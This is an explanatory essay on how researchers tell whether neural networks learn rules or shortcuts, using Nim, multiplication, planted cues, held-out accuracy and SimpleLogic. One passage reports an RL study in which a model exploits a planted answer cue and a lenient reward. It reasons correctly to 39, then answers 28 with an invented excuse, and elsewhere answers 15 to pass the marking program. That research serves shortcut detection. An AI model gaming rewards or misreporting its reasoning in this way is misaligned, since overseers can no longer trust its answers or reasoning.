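This matters for Nim with several piles, because each binary digit of the nim-sum depends on whether an odd number of piles have a 1 in that position. A network that had learned this only for the numbers of 1s in its training data could do well on new positions with the same number of piles but fail with more piles.

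### Multiplication and matched fragments

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested large language models on three tasks that require many steps: multiplying multi-digit numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list so that no two are next to each other and the sum is as large as possible. In the list 4, 5, 4, the right choice is both 4s, but someone who started with the largest number would take the 5 and could then take neither 4. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time.

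Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, covering nearly every product up to a certain size, to test whether training on many examples would help. The model became almost perfect on held-out problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training on worked solutions did not close this gap. Grokking, a delayed improvement in generalization, did not occur even in a $50,000 run that continued far beyond the point where accuracy on familiar sizes had levelled off. Researchers had already seen a similar gap on SimpleLogic, a set of generated logic problems.

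"Faith and Fate" argues that language models match fragments of computations they have seen and string them together, without learning the whole procedure. It attributes the models' successes partly to training examples that contained the same partial computations as the test problem. The paper also predicted which parts of an answer a model could get right without doing the full calculation. For example, the product of 347 and 268 must end in 6, because 7 × 8 = 56, and its first digit is largely predictable from the first digits of the two factors. The models had learned these patterns.

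The evidence does not settle the matter, because a model that had learned the full procedure might also be more reliable on the steps it had practised most. Dziri and colleagues also suggest that models could fail on large problems because small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 50-step calculation without a mistake only about 60% of the time. You would therefore expect low scores on long problems from a model that used a shortcut or from one that followed the correct procedure with occasional slips.

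In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. It scored below 1% when trained only on questions and answers, as did a 12-layer network. They then trained the two-layer network with worked steps, removing a few at each stage until only the question and answer were left, and it scored 100%.

Bai and colleagues found part of the procedure in the successful network's weights. The first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results, and the second layer retrieves those needed for each digit of the answer. The network represents digits with sines and cosines, much as the modular-addition network does. The network with ordinary training never learned the four middle digits of the product, which depend on many of these stored results. But it could learn them without worked steps if it was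 also trained to predict a running sum.

So the failure came from the training method, not from a limit on what a transformer can compute. This weakens Dziri and colleagues' suggestion that transformers might be inherently limited on such problems. It does not answer their main finding, because the 100% is for numbers of the same length as those in training. GPT-4's score is also out of date. Bai and colleagues note that some recent proprietary models solve multi-digit multiplication, though perhaps by using an outside tool.

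### The order in which a network learns to add

In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the network learned the middle digits last, if at all. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which a model learns digits in a simpler task, adding four numbers between 0 and 999, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. They trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters on a million such sums and tracked its error on each digit of the answer.

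Children start with the units because each column may carry into the next. The transformer learned the thousands digit first and the units last, even when the researchers reversed the answers so that it had to write the units first, which should have made the children's method easier.

Zhao and colleagues explain this by what you can infer from each input digit alone. If you know only that the first number begins with 9, you can expect a larger total, which helps you predict the total's thousands digit but not its hundreds digit, because the other numbers are random and make every hundreds digit equally likely. The inputs' hundreds digits help you predict the total's hundreds digit once you also know how much carries into the thousands. Each digit the network learns therefore makes the next one down easier to learn.

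They tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The network failed to learn the lower digits, with error rates close to the 90% expected from random guessing. The random digits themselves might have disrupted training, so they repeated the test with correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the loss. Error rates on the other three digits again stayed near 90%. The network had needed the thousands digit as a first step, which no calculation by hand requires.

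A network that learns in an unusual order may still end up with the rule, so Zhao and colleagues looked for evidence of lasting harm in a network that sorted lists of four numbers. It got 1.7% of ordinary test lists wrong, sometimes by combining digits from two different inputs into one number. They compared lists containing pairs such as 6582 and 6689, where the hundreds and units digits are in the same order, with lists containing pairs such as 6589 and 6682, where they are in opposite orders. The network mixed up digits in 3.6% of the first kind and 6.6% of the second. The units should have no influence once the hundreds differ, so this works much like a conflict test, which the network partly failed.

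Using larger networks, using a pretrained model with a billion parameters, and training on worked steps did not produce the human order either. Zhao and colleagues also gave ten open-source language models school word problems with one to six extra clauses, each adding a number to the final sum. All ten models became less accurate as the number of clauses increased. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the same mechanism is responsible. Accuracy could also fall because longer sums give a model more chances to make a mistake.

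### What a two-player game adds

In all of these tasks except the logic and list puzzles, you can compute the answer more or less by following the task's definition. For example, someone who knows what "twice" means can carry out "jump twice". The rules of single-pile Nim specify how many objects you may take and who wins, but not the division used in the winning strategy. To work out that strategy from the rules, you have to consider every reply your opponent could make.

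Researchers can test a model's knowledge of a game's rules separately from its knowledge of the strategy. If there are 45 objects and a player may take at most 7 per turn, taking 8 breaks the rules, while taking 3 is legal but loses against good play. Some experiments, such as those on networks that learn Othello from lists of legal moves, test only knowledge of the rules.

A game also gives every position a value, and these values must be consistent. A position is won if at least one legal move leads to a lost position, and lost if none does. If a model labels a pile of 45 as won, it must label at least one of the piles from 38 to 44 as lost. Otherwise its answers contradict each other, which you could detect without knowing the strategy.

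The opponent makes the test harder to pass with a partial method, because a winning strategy has to work against every reply. A fixed test set contains only the positions its designer thought to include, but an opponent who suspects a weakness can steer the game towards it.

If the training data pair each pile with its winning move, the program that wrote the data has already found the strategy, and the network only has to solve a division problem similar to modular addition. Such an experiment can show whether the network learned the rule behind the moves, but not whether it could have worked out the strategy from the rules of the game. Testing that would require the network to start from the rules or learn by playing.

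## How is a shortcut put into training data on purpose?

When a network fails on longer sums or new combinations of words, researchers have to guess from its errors what it learned instead of the rule. They can avoid this guesswork by building a shortcut into the training data on purpose, which is called a *planted shortcut*. They then know in advance how a model that relies on it will answer every test question.

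### The recipe

1. Choose a rule that gives the right answer to every valid input, such as dividing by m + 1 in single-pile Nim.
2. Choose a cue that the rule ignores. It should be easier to read than the rule is to compute, or training may not favour it.
3. Set the *agreement rate*, which is how often the cue points to the right answer in the training data.
4. Remove accidental cues, meaning any other features that happen to give the answer away.
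5. Train the model, and if possible train a second one that cannot use the planted cue, for comparison.
6. At test time, break the link between the cue and the answer and leave everything else as it was.

The last step matters because a model can also lose accuracy when the test questions are longer or harder. If only the cue has changed, difficulty can't explain the drop.

### Three ways to play Nim

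In a made-up example, a network learns single-pile Nim with a limit of 7. Each question gives a player's name and a pile size, and the answer is the number of objects to take, or "no winning move" if the pile is a multiple of 8. The eight possible answers, one for each remainder when the pile size is divided by 8, appear equally often in the training data.

The cue is the player's name, and each name is paired with one remainder when the pile is divided by 8. Ada always faces piles with remainder 0, Ben piles with remainder 1, and so on through Cleo, Dev, Eli, Fay, Gus and Hana, whose piles have remainder 7. In training, "Fay faces 45 objects" has the answer 5. A network can get this by finding the remainder of 45 divided by 8, or by learning that Fay always takes 5.

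Suppose the researchers then test the network on new piles in three ways. They give each pile a name that belongs to its residue, leave the name out ("A player faces 45 objects"), or use a name that belongs to a different residue ("Cleo faces 45 objects").

| What the network does | Name agrees | Name absent | Name conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the pile and ignores the name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
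| Uses the name and ignores the pile | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Uses the name if there is one, and otherwise divides | 100% | 100% | 0% |

All three networks pass the first test, a random held-out set. The network that ignores the pile fails when the names are removed, because it can then only guess among eight answers. The third network passes that test too and fails only the conflict test, because it has learned to divide but doesn't do so when a name is available. This could easily happen with a pretrained model that could already divide before it saw any names.

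The other two tests are still needed alongside the conflict test. Without the test that removes the names, you couldn't tell whether a network that scored 0% on conflicts had learned to divide.

How the researchers choose the conflicting names also matters. If they drew a name at random for each pile, one in eight would be right by luck. The two networks that use names would then score 12.5%, which looks like guessing.

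### The shortcut rate

Low accuracy on a conflict test shows that something went wrong, but the model may just have been confused by the change. The *shortcut rate* is the share of conflict-test answers that match the shortcut's prediction. For n conflict questions, with s(x) for the shortcut's answer to question x:

shortcut rate = (number of questions where the model's answer equals s(x)) / n

In the Nim example, the network that ignores names has a shortcut rate of 0%, and the other two have a rate of 100%. A network that guessed at random would be right on 12.5% of the conflict questions and match the name on another 12.5%. The remaining 75% of its answers would match neither the correct answer nor the name, so its errors would be very different from those of a network that used the names.

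The shortcut rate can also take values in between. At 40%, the network might use the name for some piles and divide for others. It might also learn a rough heuristic, such as checking whether the pile is odd or even, and use the name only to choose among the remaining answers.

If a question has only two possible answers, the shortcut rate adds no information beyond accuracy, because every wrong answer is the one the shortcut gives. Researchers then have to look for accuracy well below 50%, as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT.

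### Cues hidden in a worked solution

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, measured shortcut rates for six planted cues. They trained small transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The models wrote out every step before the answer, which is called *chain of thought*, and the researchers hid the cues in these steps.

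One cue let the network copy its answer from an earlier step. Suppose an inner calculation returns 3. The outer expression squares this twice, giving 81, which reduces to 1, and then adds a second number. In training, Yang and colleagues always chose the second number so that the total equaled the inner value. Here it would be 2, because 1 + 2 = 3. At test time, they drew the second number without this constraint. If it is 6, the right answer is 7, but a network that copies will still answer 3.

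They planted another cue by selecting examples, without altering any expression. The task was to say whether a sum is even, and the cue was whether the final answer fell at an odd or even position in the text. For training they kept only examples in which the position matched the answer, and for testing only examples in which it didn't.

The other four cues were a number used in a hidden intermediate step, the sum of the first three values returned by the inner calculation, the sum of the last three, and the sum of the positions where that calculation returned 0. Each was reduced to a single digit.

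For comparison, a second network of the same design was trained on the same expressions. It handled each sub-calculation separately and received only the result of any calculation inside it, so it had no access to the cues. Each test had 300 expressions.

| Planted cue | Accuracy when the cue agrees | Accuracy when the link is broken | Shortcut rate | Accuracy of the comparison network when the link is broken |
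|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value returned by an inner calculation | 100% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Number in a hidden step | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three returned values | 100% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three returned values | 100% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Sum of the positions of zeros | 100% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 100% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

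The comparison network shows that the test questions were answerable. In the first five rows, the answer is one of ten digits, so a network guessing at random would match the cue only about 10% of the time. Rates of 70% to 99% are strong evidence that the network was using the cues. The last row has only two possible answers, so the shortcut rate is 100% minus the accuracy. The accuracy of 9.7% is still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

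In the fourth row, about a fifth of the answers matched neither the rule nor the cue. The network may have added the last three values incorrectly, or it may have learned a related pattern that nobody planned.

It's surprising that the network learned some of these cues. In the three rows about sums, the correct last step was to add two digits written in the text, which seems easier than adding up the positions of zeros. Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a procedure that fits the training data and has a shorter description than the intended rule, but a procedure that looks short to a person may not be short for a network. Researchers who plant a cue therefore need to test whether the model picks it up, even if the cue seems obviously easier or harder than the rule.

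### Removing the cue and reversing it

Researchers can also plant a cue in the training data for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model produces its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*When Confidence Rises Too Early*, 2026) did this by numbering each mathematics question with its correct answer, so a question whose answer was 39 would be question 39.

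The researchers first trained a comparison model on the questions without this cue. They then trained with the cue until the model earned more reward than the comparison model. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, the reward rose during training, but the model failed when they removed the number or made it misleading. These two changes correspond to the second and third tests in the Nim example, so the model resembles the network that uses the name and has no other reliable method.

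Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model loses its reasoning ability, but in one response it reasoned correctly and then discarded the result. The question asked how many students take only mathematics in a class of 93 where 70 take mathematics, 54 take a foreign language, and everyone takes at least one. The answer is 93 − 54 = 39. With the cue present, the model answered 39. Without it, the model again worked out 39 but then answered 28, writing that 28 was a better fit for the options "typically provided in such problems", although the question offered none.

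Someone who read only the response with the cue would see an ordinary, correct solution. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to identify shortcut responses from the written reasoning, it scored 0.62 on this model and cue, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Their own method scored 0.90. It interrupts the model after each step, makes it answer immediately, and measures how concentrated its probabilities are. Confidence tended to be high near the start of responses that relied on a shortcut, while it usually grew more gradually in the others.

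These scores depend on how the researchers identified shortcut responses. They counted a response as a shortcut if the model was right with the cue and wrong without it. An unreliable model will sometimes be right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so some of these responses may have had nothing to do with the cue.

The same study planted a shortcut in the reward as well as in the questions. The marking program accepted any answer that was either correct or divisible by 5. On a question whose answer was 16, a model trained with this reward did most of the algebra correctly and then answered 15. Checking the data alone would not reveal this kind of shortcut, because the questions contained no cue.

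A different group, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), used all three kinds of test in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* to study COCONUT. In this method, the model replaces written reasoning with lists of numbers taken from its last layer and fed back in as input. People can't read these intermediate steps, so a test that depends only on the answers is especially useful.

Researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 3 8B Instruct on general-knowledge questions that require several facts. Before each question, they placed a passage containing plenty of information related to the right answer, but not the answer itself. The model then scored nearly 100% when the passage favoured the right answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost 0% when the passage favoured a wrong answer. A model fine-tuned without these passages scored slightly above 60% on all three tests.

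These results follow the same pattern as those of the network that uses the name and ignores the pile. (13% is close to 12.5% only by coincidence, since the questions did not have eight answers to choose from.) But the passages are a less clean cue than the names, because a name has nothing to do with Nim, while someone answering a question might reasonably treat a passage on the subject as evidence.

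Zhang and colleagues think the unreadable steps encouraged the shortcut. After the first pass through the training data, when the model still reasoned in words, the passage caused errors in 20% of cases where it favoured a wrong answer. From the second pass onwards, that figure was nearly 100%. But by then the model had also had more practice with the passages. Training another model on the same passages for just as long, while it continued to reason in words, would separate the two explanations.

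### Keeping accidental cues out

A planted cue is only informative if the data don't contain other cues. Suppose the Nim researchers used piles below 1,000 for training and larger ones for the conflict test. A network might then fail the test because of the larger numbers, and the researchers could wrongly attribute the failure to the names.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses random predicate names, shuffled order and randomised corruption to guard against accidental cues. A predicate names a property or relation, such as "is red" or "is the parent of". Random names keep a pretrained model from using its existing associations with familiar words. Shuffling keeps the order of the facts from giving away the answer.

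Nim shows why the corruption should be random. Suppose the model has to decide whether a proposed move wins, and the program makes each losing move by adding 1 to the winning move. The winning moves run from 1 to 7, so the losing moves run from 2 to 8. "Take 1" is then always right and "take 8" is always wrong (and illegal), which the model could learn without looking at the pile. If the program instead draws each losing move at random from the other six legal moves, every number from 1 to 7 is right as often as it is wrong.

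Yang and colleagues also had to keep the planted cue away from their comparison network. If the outer expression had only multiplied the inner value by 3, the network could have worked backwards to that value, because each of the ten digits gives a different last digit. Raising the inner value to the fourth power prevents this, because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give 1 as the last digit. For the cues based on sums, they chose inner calculations so that the same final result appeared with different values of the cue.

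They also rejected some designs after trying them. In one, the comparison network's input did not show which of two returned values to use, so the network sometimes failed even though it had no access to the shortcut. Including that design would have made the comparison meaningless.

A shortcut is hard to define for inputs where the rule itself makes part of the calculation unnecessary. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained a small transformer on calculations of the form (a − b) × c → d × c → answer, where d is the value of the bracket and d × c is the written step. Some calculations used a plus sign instead of the minus, and all kept only the remainder after division by 38. They treat the values 0, 2 and 19 for c as a shortcut feature, because the answer is then likely to be 0 and the network can skip the written step.

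How often the answer is 0 varies greatly among the three values of c. If c is 0, the answer is always 0. If c is 19, the answer is 0 whenever d is even, which is half the time. If c is 2, the answer is 0 only when d is 0 or 19, which is about 5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the network relied on the written step by replacing d with a random number and recording how often the final answer stayed the same. A network that skips the step should usually keep its answer. They conclude that the network skipped the step more often for the special values. In one sentence they describe the rate of unchanged answers as lower for these values, which would mean the opposite, but two other measures in the appendix support their conclusion.

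A larger problem with this test is that changing d makes no difference to the right answer when c is 0, so even a network that follows every step perfectly will keep its answer. If all the numbers are equally common, such a network would keep its answer about 52% of the time on the special values, compared with about 8% on the full test. The other two measures have the same weakness. A gap between the two test sets therefore does not by itself show that the network took a shortcut. By the definitions used here, c is not really a cue either, because the rule depends on it.

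### Are planted cues too clean?

A planted cue usually appears in every training example and always predicts the right answer. Natural cues tend to be rarer and less reliable. The word-overlap heuristic, for example, applied to fewer than 1% of MNLI pairs and was sometimes wrong even on those. A model that relies on a perfect cue might learn to ignore one that is often wrong, so experiments with planted cues could exaggerate how much models rely on shortcuts.

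Researchers can address part of this objection by varying the agreement rate. In the Nim example, suppose that the name is right with probability q, and that when it is wrong, it is equally likely to point to any of the other seven answers. A network that uses only the name, and gives it the right amount of confidence, has an average loss of

L(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/7).

Blind guessing has a loss of ln 8, or 2.08, and perfect play has a loss of 0. The table shows how much of that reduction the network can get from the name alone:

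| Agreement rate | Loss using only the name | Share of the possible reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.08 | 0% |
| 50% | 1.67 | 20% |
| 75% | 1.05 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.52 | 75% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 96% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

When the name predicts the right answer 100% of the time, a network that uses it can't lower its loss by learning to divide. At 90%, learning to divide could still remove a quarter of the original loss. Researchers can train a network at each rate and measure its shortcut rate on the same conflict test. If networks stop following names that are right 95% of the time, results with a perfect cue are weak evidence about natural cues. If they still follow names at 75%, the objection to using a perfect cue is much weaker.

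Zhang, Tang and colleagues planted an imperfect cue in a set of multiple-choice training questions by making option C the correct answer about 75% of the time. They then tested the trained model on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the options. Accuracy fell only slightly, but about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original questions.

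One plausible explanation is that the model answered from knowledge when it could and chose C when it was unsure. That policy would differ from all three in the Nim example, and a perfect cue might never have revealed it. The 70% is a share of the wrong answers only, so it is not a shortcut rate. If the model got 60% of the questions right, for example, it would have wrongly chosen C on 28% of all questions. Since C is wrong on 75% of the questions, its shortcut rate would be 28/75, or about 37%.

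Wang and colleagues varied reliability more systematically in their main experiments. These used calculations such as 3 × 5 − 4 → 15 − 4 → 11, done with remainders after division by 97. A network can get the final answer from the written step (15 − 4), which takes one operation, or from the original expression (3 × 5 − 4), which takes two. The researchers controlled how reliable the easier and harder sources were by corrupting each with random numbers at different rates.

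When about 1% of the original expressions and 10% of the written steps were corrupted, the network first relied on the written steps, which were easier to use, and was right about 90% of the time. It then became uncertain whenever the two sources disagreed, and finally switched to the original expressions and reached about 99% accuracy. When both sources were corrupted at 10%, it remained uncertain about disagreements until training ended. At low rates of corruption, it kept using the written steps even when the original expressions were slightly more reliable.

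Wang and colleagues consider the switch a failure because they want models to follow their own written reasoning. But it also suggests that a network can abandon an easy source of answers if that source is wrong often enough and training lasts long enough, which a result at 100% agreement could not have shown.

Researchers can't assume that a network will switch at the same point on other tasks. When Wang and colleagues made the original expression harder to evaluate, the network tolerated more errors in the written step before it switched. A deeper network switched sooner. Even when training sets were drawn from the same distribution with different random seeds, networks switched at different times and sometimes ended up behaving differently, so one run at each agreement rate is not enough.

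Varying the agreement rate also doesn't test the effect of how often a cue appears. If only 1% of the Nim questions included a name, the network would have to learn to divide for the other 99%, but it might still use the name whenever there was one. A random held-out set would contain few names, and if those names were always right, the network would get a perfect score. To find the shortcut, researchers would need a conflict test in which every question had a name. That is easy to build if they planted the cue themselves, but much harder if they first have to discover that the cue exists, as with a natural cue in chess notation.

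## What does accuracy on held-out examples show about rule learning?

A perfect score on a random held-out set rules out plain memorisation and limits how often the network can be wrong on inputs of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the network learned the rule.

Suppose a network learns single-pile Nim with a limit of 7 from random piles smaller than one million, and then answers correctly for 1,000 new piles. A memorized table of the training piles would not include the new ones, and guessing among the eight answers (1 to 7, or "no winning move") would get only about 125 right. The network must therefore have learned some pattern that also applies to new piles.

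If the network's error rate on this distribution is 0.3%, its chance of getting all 1,000 independently drawn piles right is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so a perfect score puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at 0.3%. With no errors in n tests, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a perfect score on 10,000 piles would lower it to 0.03%. Ten errors in 1,000 would put it at about 1.7%.

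This calculation assumes that the researchers tested one network once. If they trained 20 networks that each had an error rate of 0.3%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one got all 1,000 piles right. Reporting only that network would make the result look better than it is.

### Errors that a random test can miss

An error rate of 0.3% can matter if the errors all fall in one range of piles. Piles under 2,000 make up only 0.2% of the piles below a million. A network could be wrong on every one of them, including any pile that people would play with, and a test of 1,000 random piles would still include none of them with probability 0.998^1000, or about 13.5%. Another 27% of the time, the test would include exactly one, and the network would score 99.9%, with a single error that most people would dismiss as a slip.

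Researchers would need about 1,500 random tests for a 95% chance of sampling the region at least once. They would need far fewer if they first drew the number of digits and then a pile size with that many digits, so that short numbers appeared as often as long ones.

More tests don't help when the region never appears in the distribution. Suppose researchers use only piles from 0 to 99 and from 200 to 299, and set aside a random fifth of them for testing. A network could divide only the last two digits by 8 instead of the whole number. For a pile of 245, the rule and the shortcut both give 5, because 245 = 30 × 8 + 5 and 45 = 5 × 8 + 5.

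The shortcut, which uses only the last two digits, agrees with the rule on every pile in this distribution. Piles below 100 have no other digits, and for piles from 200 to 299 the shortcut ignores 200, which is a multiple of 8. For piles from 100 to 199 it ignores 100, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8, so its answer is always off by 4. From 145, the winning move is to take 1, but the shortcut takes 5. From 100, the winning move is to take 4, but the shortcut finds no winning move.

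| Test piles | Divide the whole number | Divide the last two digits |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out piles from 0–99 and 200–299 | 100% | 100% |
| 400–499 | 100% | 100% |
| 100–199 | 100% | 0% |
| All piles below 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

The test on 400–499 uses larger numbers than any in training, but the shortcut still passes because 400 is also a multiple of 8.

The training data do not determine the answers for 100–199. Each of those 100 piles has eight possible answers, so there are 8^100 ways to fill in that range, or about 2 × 10^90, all compatible with perfect scores in training and on the held-out set. A random split, however large, cannot distinguish between procedures that give the same answers across the whole distribution.

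Which procedure a network learns may then depend on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that, in every application it examined, models with equivalent held-out performance behaved differently on tests of specific weaknesses. The difference could come from a choice as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights.

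### Near-perfect scores on logic problems

The training data in the Nim example had a deliberate gap. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can learn the wrong procedure even when the training distribution covers every possible problem.

Each problem in the SimpleLogic task gives a list of facts, a list of if-then rules, and a query. For example, the facts might be that Alice is calm and Alice is honest. The rules might be that anyone calm and honest is kind, and that anyone kind is patient. If the query is whether Alice is patient, the label is True, because you can prove it in two steps. If you can't prove the query, the label is False. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't matter.

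A procedure called forward chaining solves every such problem. It starts with the facts, applies every rule whose conditions have been proved, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a BERT network by hand so that each layer after the first performed one round of forward chaining. The training problems needed at most six steps, and this network solved every problem that needed up to ten, so BERT is able to represent the procedure.

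They then tried to teach BERT the task from examples. More than 99.99% of all possible problems have the maximum 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so choosing uniformly among them would have given almost no variety in size. They instead wrote two programs that vary it. The *rule-priority* program picks facts and rules at random and then works out which adjectives are provable. The *label-priority* program first marks each adjective True or False and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either program can produce any SimpleLogic problem, though not with the same probability. Each dataset had 560,000 examples, with equal numbers of problems for each length from zero to six steps.

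| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
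| Both | Altered label-priority | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

BERT did well on problems from the program that generated its training data and badly on problems from the other program. Training on both didn't fix this. When Zhang and colleagues changed the label-priority program slightly, so that provable queries tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%. The network trained on label-priority problems also did better on six-step rule-priority problems than on two-step ones, which would be very strange if it were chaining rules.

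Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to *statistical features*, properties of a problem that correlate with its label. One is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more things provable but never fewer, so problems with more rules are more likely to be labeled True. Among rule-priority problems, 49.9% of those with 38 rules were True, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. Forward chaining doesn't use the number of rules, so the count is a cue to the label rather than part of the reasoning. The correlation follows from the logic and was not added deliberately, though its strength depends on the program that generates the problems.

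To test whether BERT used the number of rules as a cue, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the rule-priority data in which half of the problems were True at every rule count up to 80. On the six-step problems in this version, the original network's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. They say that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the drop. That seems slightly too strong, because balancing also leaves more False problems with many rules, and these may be harder. But a network trained on the balanced data got 94.4% of the same problems right, so they were not much harder. That network also scored 68.1% on six-step label-priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the original, so removing the cue helped, but most of the gap in accuracy between rule-priority and label-priority problems remained.

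The number of problems you have to discard grows quickly as you remove more cues together. Of the rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are True. If you also fix the number of rules at 58 and keep the average rule length within a narrow range, 99.1% are True. To balance that group, you can keep only as many True problems as there are False ones, so you need to generate more than 55 times as many problems as you keep. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove all such features, and that learning to reason from data is therefore difficult.

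The second part of that conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because the cues are imperfect and a network can still lower its loss by learning the rule, as the modular-addition network did. The experiment does show that near-perfect accuracy on problems from one program is weak evidence of rule learning, even if that program can generate every possible problem. Some kinds of problem may be so rare in its output that getting them wrong hardly affects the score.

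### What later work found

Larger models can now solve SimpleLogic problems. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) generated two sets of 3,600 problems that needed up to 11 steps. In one set, they replaced the adjectives with strings of random characters, such as "a#d}". OpenAI's GPT-5 solved every problem in both sets without any training on the task. By the 3/n estimate, its error rate on problems of each kind is at most about 0.08%. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and it took about 90 hours per set on average.

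Most of the other models did much worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with adjectives and 65% with random characters, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, scored 64% and 65%. Roy and colleagues also fine-tuned several small models on problems of up to seven steps. With adjectives, these models' average accuracy fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 50% on the hardest. So SimpleLogic no longer shows a limit on what language models can do, but small models that answer immediately still do poorly on it.

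The task would be simpler if every SimpleLogic rule had only one condition. You could then draw each adjective as a point and each rule as an arrow, and ask whether a path leads from a fact to the query. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the similar question of whether two points in a network of points and lines are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can answer it when connected points are at most 3^L steps apart, which is nine steps for two layers and 27 for three.

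Ye and colleagues found that training graphs within this limit pushed the model towards the exact algorithm, while larger graphs pushed it towards a heuristic based on how many lines meet at each point. When they removed the larger graphs, standard transformers also learned the algorithm. This result is more hopeful than Zhang and colleagues', because it suggests that researchers can get a network to learn the rule without removing every cue. But it doesn't fully explain the SimpleLogic failures, since BERT had enough layers for ten steps and its training problems needed at most six.

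*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) also found that small transformers could learn to search graphs when trained on the right distribution. But they had more difficulty as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't help.

### Withholding part of the rule

A designed split can rule out explanations of a good score that a random split can't, but each design rules out only some of them. The narrowest design leaves one piece of the rule out of training and tests whether the network can fill it in. A network that succeeds didn't copy the answer from a training example and, with a suitable rule, didn't rely on similar examples either.

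Gray built such a test from a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update together at every step. Under one of the study's rules, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. This is the same calculation as one column of the nim-sum for three piles. Three cells can form eight patterns, so the rule is a table with eight entries.

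Gray hid one entry from a two-layer transformer. Suppose it was 101, whose correct output is 0. Rows containing 101 still appeared in the training data, but the loss left out the network's prediction for the middle cell's next value wherever 101 occurred. The network therefore never received a direct correction for this entry.

The network received an indirect training signal about the hidden pattern. Gray had it predict four steps in succession, using each prediction as the input for the next step. A wrong value for the hidden pattern at one step causes wrong predictions for neighbouring cells at the next, and the loss includes those. With a single step, the visible outputs contain no information about the hidden pattern's value, but a separate program confirmed that two steps are enough to determine it.

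The odd-or-even rule is useful here because changing any one cell reverses the answer, which in effect makes this a conflict test between the rule and judging by similarity. The correct output for 101 is 0, but the three most similar patterns, 001, 111 and 100, all have the output 1. A method that predicts from the most similar examples will therefore give the wrong answer. So will a majority vote over all seven visible patterns, since four have the output 1 and three have the output 0. Gray proved that several standard methods of this kind must fail, including nearest neighbours and random forests, and they scored 0% in practice.

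After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 transformers had recovered the missing entry. Average accuracy on it was 10.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so most networks were consistently giving the answer expected from similarity. Gray then trained networks for 220 passes on the six patterns that had failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. The best networks reached 100%. In two of these, Gray fitted a formula to the outputs and recovered the odd-or-even rule exactly.

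Another automaton in the study uses five cells instead of three, which gives 32 patterns, and Gray hid eight of them. All ten networks succeeded, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. None succeeded when they predicted only one step ahead, and their accuracy of 63.1% was about what you would get by always giving the most common answer. This is good evidence that the networks learned the missing entries from the later steps.

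Gray concludes that transformers can learn rules they have never seen. This is true in the sense that the transformers were never shown the missing output, but the later steps contained enough information to work it out. Nothing in the data for the Nim network trained on 0–99 and 200–299 depends on the answer for 145, so the automaton result gives no reason to expect that network to learn full division.

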